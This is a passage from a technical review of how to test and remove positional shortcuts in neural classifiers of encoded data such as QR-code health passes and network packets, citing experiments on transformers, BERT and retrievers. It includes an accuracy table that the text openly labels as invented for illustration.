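A low score from a linear model doesn't rule out a positional shortcut if the codes have different masks, because a single weighted sum can't combine a module with the mask number. Developers can remove the mask first or train a separate linear model for each mask pattern.

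### Moving the field

A shifted-layout test examines the network itself. Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic via Position Curriculum*, ran one on a small transformer that reads text character by character. The transformer had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. It trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs, always in the same simple format, and scored 96.8% on pairs it hadn't seen.

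Yudin then put filler text in front of the sum and tested 100 pairs at each of seven positions, repeating the experiment with three networks. Accuracy was 99.0% when the sum started at character 0, but only 0.7% when it started at character 8. At the five later positions, it was between 0.3% and 1.3%. Guessing would score about 1%.

The transformer was almost perfect at one position and no better than guessing at the other six. Its accuracy averaged 14.9% over all seven, which could be mistaken for a weak ability to handle any position, so developers should report accuracy at each position separately.

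Tests should also include positions outside the training range. Another of Yudin's networks trained on sums that started between characters 10 and 70. It scored at least 97% at every tested position in that range, but 8.0% at character 8 and 5.7% at character 0.

A model can also make more errors at positions within the range if training skipped them. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026), a model learned the rules of a board game with objects placed only on the white squares of a checkerboard. When at least one object was on a new square, errors increased substantially for most rules, even though every new square was next to squares used in training.

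Shifting the whole picture cannot replace this test, because moving a QR code across the canvas also moves its finder patterns, and the class word stays at the same place within the code.

### Training layouts against test layouts

A version of this test that takes more computation is to train a network on each layout and test every network on every layout. Ko and colleagues did part of this with BERT, a language model that they trained to mark the answer to a question in a passage. In one training set, the answer was always in the first sentence. The scores below are F1 in percent, which here measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

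| Training examples | Answer in the first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,263 with the answer in the first sentence | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| 28,263 chosen at random | Not reported | Not reported | 85.06 |
| All 87,599 | 88.68 | 88.61 | 88.63 |

The random sample is a control with the same number of examples as the first-sentence set, so a shortage of data can't explain the low score of 37.48.

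The team also cut every passage in the first-sentence set down to its first sentence and retrained BERT. Its score on all test questions rose to 81.18. This suggests that BERT had learned from the full passages to ignore later sentences, which never contained an answer.

For the health passes, the smallest such grid would have two training layouts, with the class word first or last, and the same two test layouts. Leygonie and colleagues tested only the two combinations in which the training and test layouts match. If scores are high for those combinations and low for the other two, each network depends on the layout it was trained on. If one test layout gives low scores even for the network trained on it, that layout is difficult in itself.

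Their experiment with Facebook and Twitter codes doesn't fill the gap, because the site's name always started at the ninth character.

### Changing what is at the old place

When accuracy drops after a field moves, the network may still be reading the old place, or the new image may have disrupted its classification in some other way. A content swap distinguishes these explanations by moving the true field to a new place and putting the opposite class's content in the old one. If the network still reads the old place, its accuracy will fall to almost zero, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers used the same logic when they planted another class's pixel in a photograph.

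Another useful test removes the informative content, so that only position can affect the decision. *Maya a1* (2026) examines a model that chooses from a list of options. Changing the order of the options altered 25.8% of the original model's decisions, but only 7.2% after further training on shuffled lists. When all twelve options were identical, the retrained model still favoured some positions by a factor of 2.2, compared with 4.9 before retraining. The options' content had partly hidden this remaining preference.

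In encoded images, developers can replace the class word with the same neutral word in both classes and leave everything else unchanged. A classifier that still predicts the original labels must be using another cue, such as a difference in layout.

### Tampering with regions

If developers don't know which positions matter, they can alter one region of the image after another and record the effect. Jacobs and colleagues found this way that the VPN classifier relied on the first 128 bytes, although changing the three bytes in their decision tree had made no difference.

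Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, in *Patch Shortcuts*, used a related method to map where a ResNet-50 that decided whether a road scene contained a car was sensitive. They took small patches that contained no car but resembled one to a simpler network, and copied each patch to 198 positions in the image it came from. The patches fooled the classifier most easily in the lower part of the image, especially on the side of the oncoming lane, and hardly at all above street level.

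An inserted patch creates artificial edges, so the team ran controls. On average, the chosen patches produced a false "car" at 20.6 positions per image and random patches at 11.9. When the team shuffled the pixels within the chosen patches or replaced them with their average colour, the figure dropped to between 5 and 8, which is roughly what edges and similar artefacts cause by themselves.

Jacobs and colleagues warn that altered data must remain realistic. In a version 3 QR code at level L, for example, "invalide" and "approuve" (without its accent) at the start of the string differ in 17 data modules. These modules belong to seven codewords, the most that error correction can repair. If a researcher inverted all 17 to spell "approuve", a decoder would still return "invalide", and the test code would have no clear label. Researchers should instead change the text and encode it again, which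 also updates the error-correction data.

### Decision trees and saliency maps

A small decision tree can suggest which positions to test. Trustee, a program by Jacobs and colleagues, labels the data with the network's answers and trains a tree on a random sample. It adds examples where the tree and network disagree, trains another tree, and repeats this many times. It keeps the tree that best matches the network and can prune it to the branches that cover the most examples. It repeats the whole procedure and returns the tree that agrees most with the others.

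However, the tree describes the network only on data like the data used to build it. In another experiment, the team examined a classifier for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server reveal parts of its memory. The tree separated these attacks from other traffic by the size of the server's largest packet.

The researchers then generated 1,000 new attacks that, unlike those in the training data, closed the connection after each successful request. The classifier recognized none of them. The largest packets were about the same size as before, so the tree's rule should still have caught the attacks. The tree had again left out something the classifier relied on, which only the test with new data revealed.

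A saliency map colours each pixel by its estimated influence on a single decision. It can point to suspicious regions, but when it highlights the class word at its usual place, the network may have located the word or may always use that place. To tell which, developers need maps of the same message in two layouts. If the highlight stays at the old place after the word moves, a content swap can check whether the network depends on that place.

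Maps also vary from image to image. Jacobs and colleagues caution that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain individual decisions, can mislead if the chosen examples are unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues add that an explanation's usefulness depends on the classifier and the tool.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of dependence is the accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy on the training layout − accuracy on the shifted layout.

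Both accuracies should come from messages the network didn't see in training. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 images, this is about 1.1 percentage points near 50% and 0.2 points near 99%. For two separate test sets, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A fall from 99% to 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.2 points.

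Small gaps are easier to detect if researchers draw the same messages in both layouts. Let b be the number of messages that the network classifies correctly only in the training layout, and c the number correct only in the shifted one. The accuracy gap is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of messages. McNemar's test compares b with c and excludes messages that the network gets right in both layouts or wrong in both. Its approximate statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c).

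Suppose 30 of 2,000 passes are correct only in the training layout and 10 only in the shifted one. The accuracy gap is one percentage point, and the statistic is 20/√40 = 3.2. If layout made no difference, an imbalance at least this large would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 experiments. The effect is probably real, though it may be too small to matter in practice.

These sampling errors account for the choice of test images but not the randomness of training. The accuracy of Yudin's three baseline networks on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, whereas the sampling error for 400 pairs at that accuracy is about 0.9 points. A convincing experiment therefore needs several networks trained from different random starting weights.

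### The missing health-pass test, with invented numbers

Suppose researchers train a network on strings such as "invalide/document/Jeanne/Morel/1974". The first field is "invalide" on invalid passes and "approuve" (without the accent) on valid ones, and the second field is always "document". The shifted-layout test swaps these two fields to give "document/invalide/Jeanne/Morel/1974".

The two fields have the same length, so the name, date and padding stay where they were. All codes use version 3, level L and mask pattern 1. The module that separates "a" from "i" moves from row 20, column 28 to row 19, column 24.

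The researchers make four test sets of 2,000 codes, with 1,000 from each class. The first keeps the training layout, and the second swaps the fields. In the third, the opposite class word replaces "document" in the class word's old position, as in "approuve/invalide/Jeanne/Morel/1974", and the second field gives the true label. In the fourth, "document" replaces the class word too, and each code keeps the label of its original pass.

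All the accuracies in this table are invented.

| What the network does | Training layout | Fields exchanged | Opposite word at the old place | No class word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the old place | 99.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| Searches for "invalide" | 99.0% | 98.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Partly depends on the old place | 99.0% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Uses another cue, such as the names | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.7% |

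On every exchanged pass, the old place contains "document", so a network that reads that place gives the same answer each time and is right on half of the passes. The gap is 49 points, about 43 times its standard error. When the old place contains the opposite word, the network is almost always wrong, which confirms that it still reads that place.

For the network that searches for "invalide", the gap is only half a point. With separate test sets, the gap's standard error would be about 0.35 points, so the difference could be due to chance. In the next column, both class words appear on every pass, so the network classifies them all as invalid and scores 50%. That low score isn't a sign of dependence on position.

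The network with a 24-point gap has lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Its accuracy for each class could show, for example, whether it recognizes "invalide" in the new place but not "approuve", or recognizes both only on some passes. The researchers could then test more positions to see how the error changes with distance.

In the last row there is almost no gap, yet the network isn't reading the class word. The names on valid and invalid passes may have come from different lists. A shifted-layout test alone would have made this network look as good as the one that searches for the word. On the last two test sets, however, this network's accuracy stays high, while the word-searching network's drops to 50%.

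The researchers should also train a second network on the exchanged layout. If it scores about 99% there, a network can learn to read the new place. If it scores close to 50%, the first network's failure may have little to do with what it learned about position.

Even if the second network does well, the first may have learned to search for the word, but only in the shape it had at the start of the code. In the new place, the alignment pattern splits the word's first letter in two. Moving the word by only one character helps to check this, because it shifts the first two letters four rows up without changing their shape, and mask pattern 1 keeps their colours the same too. If the first network handles this move but not the longer one, it may be searching for a familiar shape.

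### False alarms and controls

Real layouts rarely have two fields of equal length. If developers move the class word by adding a field, they also lengthen the string, and the longer string can make a network fail for a different reason. In *Indexing* (2026), models learned to pick out a requested bit from a string. Models with perfect accuracy at the training length fell to near chance on strings twice as long. Extra bits at the end need not affect the task, since the requested bit can still be in the original part.

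Developers can separate the effects of length and position by varying each independently. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) does this with language models. For each total length, it places the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end and fills the rest with distracting text. Developers can similarly test a health pass by keeping the class word in its usual place and lengthening a field after it. If accuracy also drops in this test, the network is sensitive to length.

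A longer string may also need a larger QR version, and moving a word can change the mask even if the length stays the same. The safest approach is to keep the version, error-correction level and mask constant. If they have to vary, developers can make control QR codes with the original layout and the new settings, then measure how much the new settings alone reduce accuracy.

When several fields are rearranged at once, the network may react to the general disorder rather than to the position of one field. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) includes a good control for this. It tests two small language models that answer arithmetic problems using written steps. Shuffling all the steps lowered their accuracy. Keeping the step with the answer at the end and shuffling only the others recovered 99% and 93% of the loss, so most of the loss came from moving the answer. The same control on a health pass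 would rearrange the name and date but leave the class word where it was.

Finally, developers should run a conventional decoder on every test code. On clean codes, it should find the correct class word in every layout, which shows that 100% accuracy is possible. If the decoder fails on clean codes, the codes are faulty. On noisy codes, the decoder's accuracy isn't an upper limit, since the health-pass network outperformed it. But its success rate should be about equal in both layouts if the version, level and noise are the same. A clear difference would mean that the two test sets aren't comparable.

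## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The right remedy depends on whether the layout will change in practice. If different issuers may order the fields differently, developers can train a network on many layouts. If a technical standard fixes the order, they can give every class the same layout and let the network read fixed places. If ordinary software can decode the images, they may not need an image classifier.

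Researchers have tried only some of the remedies on encoded data. Evidence for the others comes from photographs and text.

| Remedy | Closest tests so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the field's position | Text | More training examples, and errors at positions left out |
| Hiding revealing fields | Network packets | Loss of any legitimate information in those fields |
| Giving all classes the same layout | Network packets and QR codes | Failure if the format changes |
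| Removing small cues automatically | Photographs and X-rays | Possible loss of small but genuine signals |
| Using a network less sensitive to position | Photographs, text and raw bytes | Sometimes a failure to learn the task |
| Requiring the whole string as output | QR codes with fixed settings | Very large training sets |
| Decoding with ordinary software | QR codes | Failure on badly damaged codes |

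### Change the string before encoding it

Developers can vary the position of the class word by changing the string. Field shuffling puts the fields in random order, so "invalide/Jeanne/Morel/1974" might become "Morel/1974/invalide/Jeanne". Variable padding adds a random amount of filler to individual fields, such as spaces after the first name. A random prefix adds filler of random length before the whole string, so the class word can start at any character position within a range. The filler has to follow the same rules in both classes, or its length becomes a new cue.

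All these changes have to come before encoding, so that the encoder produces a valid QR code with the class word in a new place. Sliding the finished picture across a canvas doesn't achieve this, because the word doesn't move relative to the finder patterns. Cutting out the word's modules and pasting them elsewhere would damage the code.

A version 3 code at level L holds 53 characters, so the 26-character string above leaves room for a prefix of 0 to 27 characters, which gives 28 starting positions. If developers add only a prefix, the total length hints at where the word is. They can avoid this by filling every string to 53 characters, which makes the length count the same on every code, and dividing the filler at random between the front and the back. They should also limit the range of starting positions to what the longest name allows, because otherwise the word would appear in late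 positions only on passes with short names.

### Fewer examples for each position

Leygonie and colleagues' experiment can illustrate how quickly the number of examples falls. They set aside 20% of their 15,840 training images for validation, leaving 12,672 for adjusting the weights. The table assumes that the layouts are equally common.

| What varies | Combinations | Images per combination |
|---|---|---|
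| Four correction levels | 4 | 3,168 |
| Four levels and 28 starting positions | 112 | 113 |
| Four levels, 28 positions and eight masks | 896 | 14 |

If the network had to learn each starting position separately, the team would need 28 times as many images, about 355,000, to keep 3,168 for each level at each position. Software can easily generate that many imitation passes. The transformer in *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* trained on 500,000 codes for each setting. Recordings of real network traffic are harder to collect, although developers can add or remove headers in existing recordings.

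A network needs fewer examples if what it learns at one position also applies at the others. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. Its images consist of k patches with d values each. One randomly chosen patch contains a faint signal whose sign gives the label, and the rest is noise. A network with separate weights for each patch effectively has to learn k separate problems, each from only 1/k of the examples.

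For networks trained by gradient descent and similar methods, they prove that the number of examples needed grows at different rates:

- For a convolutional network, it grows no faster than about k + d.
- For a locally connected network, which looks at one patch at a time but has separate weights for each, it grows at least as fast as kd.
- For a fully connected network, it grows at least as fast as k²d.

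With 28 positions and 64 bits for an eight-letter word, these expressions come to 92, 1,792 and 50,176. They leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the noise level, so they indicate relative difficulty, not how large a training set must be. They also assume the signal looks the same in every patch. In a QR code, the zigzag bends the word and the mask inverts parts of it, so a convolutional network would keep only some of its advantage.

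A wide range of positions isn't always harmful. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) describes transformers that label the symbols of a text with random position numbers, drawn from a range much longer than the text. On two string tasks, accuracy barely changed as the top of the range rose from 1,024 to 8,192. The paper predicts a decline if the range becomes far larger than the texts, because training would then cover too few of the numbers.

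### Moving sums around in a text

The most direct test of varied positions comes from text. Yudin trained the small arithmetic transformer from the previous section in several ways.

In the position-only version, filler text moved each sum to a random starting position. A curriculum widened the range of positions from characters 10 to 30 in the first third of training to 10 to 50 in the second and 10 to 70 in the last. The network trained on four versions of each sum. In addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers, training used a consistency loss, the average squared difference between the network's scores for the four versions. The full recipe also varied the wording and put special markers around the sum.

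The table shows average accuracy over three networks of each kind. The five later positions run from character 16 to character 64, within the curriculum's range.

| Training | Ordinary test | All seven positions | Character 0 | Character 8 | Five later positions | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple format | 96.8% | 14.9% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Varied positions | 96.5% | 71.7% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 97.7% | 60.3% |
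| Full recipe | 96.0% | 73.7% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 97.7% | 80.5% |
| Full recipe with ALiBi | 21.4% | 34.3% | 32.0% | 30.7% | 35.5% | 15.5% |

Varying the positions accounts for almost all of the improvement in the position test. The full recipe did no better than the position-only version inside the range, and its two-point lead across all seven positions came from character 8. Varied wording and markers helped with unfamiliar wording, but Yudin added both at once, so their separate effects are unknown. The position-only version also included the curriculum, the four versions and the consistency loss, so the experiment can't show whether the curriculum or the consistency loss was necessary.

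Accuracy on the ordinary test hardly changed, but the retrained networks almost completely lost the ability to read the position that the baseline read very well, because their curriculum started at character 10. Developers who vary positions should therefore include the position that real data currently use.

ALiBi replaces learned absolute positions with a bias toward nearby symbols. The network with ALiBi was about equally accurate at every position, but it never learned the task properly. Yudin suggests that the learned positions helped the network separate the numbers and group their digits.

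### Balanced positions in document search

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, varied where the relevant passage appeared in training documents. A dense retriever converts questions and documents into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by similarity to the question. They had a language model write questions about Wikipedia articles, each answerable from only the beginning, middle or end. They kept a question only if three ranking models all scored the intended part of the article highest.

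They then trained eight pretrained models on four sets of about 40,900 examples. In three sets, the relevant passage was always in the same part of the document. The fourth set was balanced.

The retrievers' positional bias followed the training data in all eight cases. For example, on questions whose evidence came very early in the passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. On questions with the latest evidence, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends. These scores are nDCG@10, which rates the top ten results from 0 to 1.

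The team measured sensitivity to position as 1 − (lowest score / highest score) across positions. On a test with short passages, balanced training reduced this value by 57 to 87% compared with each model's most sensitive one-position version. That comparison favors balanced training, but the reduction was still 39 to 76% compared with the least sensitive one-position version.

Balanced training gave the best average accuracy on this test for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three, although each position had only a third as many examples as in the one-position sets. The pretrained models must have carried over much of what they learned from one position to another. A network trained from random weights on QR codes may not do this as well.

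The balanced retrievers did worse when the test data favoured one position. On FEVER, a standard benchmark whose evidence mostly comes early, they averaged 0.357, while retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.491. On HotpotQA, which has a similar skew, the scores were 0.284 and 0.338. Balanced training did better on SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out. If a health pass always puts its class word first, training with varied positions could likewise lower accuracy without any practical benefit.

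The health-pass codes that put the class word after names of varying length give some evidence of this drawback on encoded images, but no evidence of the benefit on a new layout.

### Shuffled answers and a different input layout

*Maya a1* separates the effect of shuffling from that of additional training data. Its option-choosing model, Laya, answered 951 questions with the options in several orders.

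| Version of the model | Questions whose answer changed with the order | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Further training without shuffling | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Further training with shuffling | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Further training with shuffling and parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% |

Additional training accounted for more than three quarters of the drop from 25.8% to 7.2%. Shuffling accounted for the other 4.2 points, though that may be partly chance. Over repeated training runs, the average was 8.5% with shuffling and 11.3% without, and the best run without shuffling beat two of the four runs with it.

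Shuffling made answers to real questions more stable but didn't remove the underlying preference for some positions. In the test with twelve identical options, that preference was stronger after training with shuffling (a factor of 2.2) than after training without it (1.4).

In the parallel layout, every option starts at the same position number and the options can't attend to one another, so their order hardly affects the scores. With identical options, the factor dropped to 1.2. The model still preferred some option names to others, which is a separate bias.

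In the same study, averaging the original model's answers over several orders, without retraining, took 4.1 times as much computation and raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

The parallel layout works because the software knows where each option begins and ends. To do the same with a QR code, software would have to find the fields first, and by then it would already have located the class word.

### Testing positions that training left out

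A network trained on 28 starting positions could learn 28 fixed-place rules. Both that network and one that searches for the word would pass any test that used the same 28 positions. Yudin's retrained networks would have looked almost perfect on such a test, even though they failed just outside the training range.

Developers should therefore reserve some positions for testing from the start. With 28 positions, they could train on 0 to 9 and 14 to 23, then test on 10 to 13, which fall between the trained positions, and on 24 to 27, which fall beyond them. High accuracy on the first group but not the second would suggest that the network can interpolate between nearby layouts but can't find the word wherever it appears.

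If developers use results from the reserved positions to adjust the range or the curriculum, those positions become part of the design process, and the final test needs a different set. That set should also include other kinds of change that may occur in use, such as an additional field or a larger QR version.

### Hiding a revealing field

When a field reveals the label for a reason unrelated to the task, developers can delete or overwrite it in both training and test data. This works for network addresses, but not when a classifier reads the class word from a fixed place, because the task can't be done without that word.

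Hiding identifiers can lower scores considerably. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) classified encrypted web traffic with and without addresses, port numbers and the protocol field. Masking these fields lowered macro-F1 from 85.23% to 60.04% for the network ET-BERT and from 92.92% to 74.42% for YaTC. ByteBERT, the team's variant of ET-BERT that treats each byte as a separate symbol, made up for much of the loss, reaching 86.16% without the identifiers.

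The method of masking also affects accuracy. On the ISCX recordings, Wang and colleagues found that the network NetMamba was 83.1% accurate when they replaced addresses and ports with zeros, but 78.2% when they used random values. They attribute the difference to added noise.

Another remedy, for counters with arbitrary starting values, is to keep only the change from one packet to the next. The change in a TCP sequence number, for example, still reflects the length of a packet. On one set of VPN recordings, this lowered NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 87.0%, while a decision tree lost only half a percentage point. The best treatment varied between datasets and classifiers, so developers can't rely on a universal list of fields to delete.

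Training on randomized values can also make a classifier worse on normal data. *Padding Matters* (2025) examines tools that find where functions begin in program files. Compilers often fill the gaps between functions with a characteristic byte. This byte is a useful clue, but anyone can change it without affecting the program. A model trained on files with random bytes in the gaps did worse overall on ordinary files than the original model.

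Automated design can increase a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. In *RepTC*, Chehade, Ragusa and colleagues (2026) used a search program to choose the header treatment, input length and network design that gave the highest validation accuracy within hardware limits. If the validation data share a shortcut with the training data, such a search can favour designs that keep the field that reveals the label. Preventing this would require validation data from other computers or layouts.

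### When another shortcut takes over

Removing one cue makes the error large again, and the model then learns whatever reduces it fastest. This may be a backup shortcut rather than the intended content, as in the packet classifiers that recovered after losing their most useful fields. If no other strong cue exists, accuracy may collapse, as it did in steganalysis when each image had a fresh key.

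After Liu and colleagues masked the identifiers, their best network, AlignTraffic, was 90.35% accurate on the first five recorded packets of each connection. Shuffling the contents of the first packet, but not its headers, lowered accuracy to 61.14%, while shuffling the contents of the other four lowered it only to 89.04%. The first packet often contains an unencrypted reply from the server, which may reflect lasting features of the website or the server's settings during the recording. Shuffling destroys both the content and its position, so the experiment can't show whether the network reads bytes at fixed positions.

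Health passes may contain backup shortcuts too. If "approuvé" takes an extra byte or the classes use different lists of names, a network can still tell valid passes from invalid ones after developers randomize the class word's position. The test with a neutral word in place of the class word would reveal this.

### Giving every class the same layout

A more direct remedy for a layout mismatch is to put each field at the same place in every class. For the VPN recordings, developers can remove the Ethernet header from all samples or start every sample at the IP header.

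*New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis* (Holland, Feamster and colleagues, 2020) introduced nPrint, the format that gives every header bit a fixed position. It reserves 480 positions each for the IPv4 and TCP headers, enough for the longest version of either, and pads shorter ones.

Sorting a packet into a table of named fields can lose the order of its optional TCP settings, which helps to identify a device's operating system. Keeping the original bits preserves that order. Holland and colleagues found that, across a range of models, a binary representation of these settings scored about 10% higher in F1 than a table. This comparison measures the value of the order, not of alignment itself.

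The equivalent for health passes is to put the class word first, encode both words with the same number of bytes, and fix the version, correction level and mask. The QR experiments suggest that this approach can raise accuracy. Leygonie and colleagues' network did better with the word at the start, and the transformer in *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* decoded far more codes when training used a single mask.

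Alignment removes differences between the classes, but it makes fixed-place reading easier to learn, whereas varying the positions makes it harder. Alignment is safe only if every issuer keeps to the format or software restores it before classification.

### Removing small cues automatically

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, developed a method that doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance. They put an additional network, called a lens, in front of a ResNet18 classifier. For an image I, the lens produces

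I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I,

where A marks the pixels to change and R supplies the replacements. The classifier learns to label the altered images correctly, while the lens learns to make it fail. A penalty applies when the lens changes more than a set share of the image, so it does best by erasing small, highly predictive details.

The team added a dot to each CIFAR-10 photograph, at a location that depended on the class. After training on these images, ResNet18 was 41.9% accurate on photographs without dots. With the lens it reached 69.0%, close to the 75.1% of a network trained without the shortcut. The lens did less well against a watermark across the whole image. In that experiment, on pictures of geese and pelicans, it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%, compared with 78.9% without a shortcut.

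The results depend on what share of the pixels the lens may change. The best value for the location dot was about 2.5%, roughly the size of the dot, and much higher values damaged the photographs. Müller and colleagues found this value by testing on images without the shortcut, which developers often don't have. Training could also oscillate, because the classifier stopped using a shortcut once the lens had erased it, and the lens then stopped erasing it. Also showing the classifier the original images reduced this problem.

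The method relies on shortcuts being smaller than genuine features, which is often not true of encoded images. At the 2.5% setting, the lens could change 21 modules of a version 3 QR code. The first seven letters of "approuvé" and "invalide" differ in only 17 modules, so the lens could erase most of the evidence for the class word. In the VPN recordings, by contrast, the shortcuts were spread over the first 128 of 784 bytes, about 16% of the image and far more than the lens could change at that setting.

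### Networks that are less sensitive to position

Changing the network can make some positional cues harder to use. *Random Padding Data Augmentation* (2023) used random padding during training to make the image's edges a less reliable landmark. Afterwards, a small additional network could recover hardly any position information from the convolutional network's responses. However, a QR code still has its finder patterns as landmarks.

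Removing explicit position information doesn't always prevent a positional preference in text either. One of the eight retrievers that Yu, Han and Park trained had no position encodings, yet it still developed a strong preference for the position most common in its training data. Training on balanced data reduced that preference.

*Neurlux* (2019) describes a network for encoded data in which order has little meaning. The network reads the raw bytes of reports on what a program did when it ran, and classifies the program as harmful or harmless. Convolutional filters scan the bytes, and the network keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs, so that it can recognize a piece of text anywhere in the report.

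This design would suit QR codes better if ordinary software first removed the mask and put the bits back in order. In a version 3 code at level L, a one-byte-per-letter class word would then have the same 64-bit pattern at every position. A filter 64 bits wide, moving eight bits at a time, could recognize it anywhere, even with a few flipped bits. The software would need to determine the code's orientation and read its mask number, but it wouldn't need to correct every error.

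Requiring the network to output the whole string, as in *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions*, makes it use every letter, but it can still read each one at a fixed place.

### Decoding before classifying

For a clean QR code, the simplest remedy is a standard decoder followed by a few lines of code that look for "approuvé" or "invalide" between the slashes. This works for any order of fields and needs no training images.

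Decoding can fail when the code is damaged, and pyzbar could not read many of the noisy health passes. Leygonie and colleagues caution that everyday decoders, such as those in smartphones, may do better because they usually clean up the image first.

Developers can also combine the two methods by using the decoder whenever it returns a string and the network only when it doesn't. On the familiar layout, this would preserve the network's advantage on damaged codes. If the layout changed and the network could only guess, the combination would still be right at least 77% of the time under each of the three realistic kinds of noise, compared with 50% for the network alone. This assumes that all of pyzbar's failures were codes it couldn't read. The program should report which method produced each answer, so that a person at a checkpoint can ask to scan the pass again.

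Decoding helps less when the message doesn't contain the label. Decoding a web address doesn't reveal whether it leads to a phishing site, so another classifier has to judge the text. That classifier can learn patterns specific to the collection it was trained on, as Mia and colleagues' tests on new collections suggest. For encrypted traffic, software can separate the headers into fields but can't read the protected content, so a classifier can still use addresses and timestamps as shortcuts.
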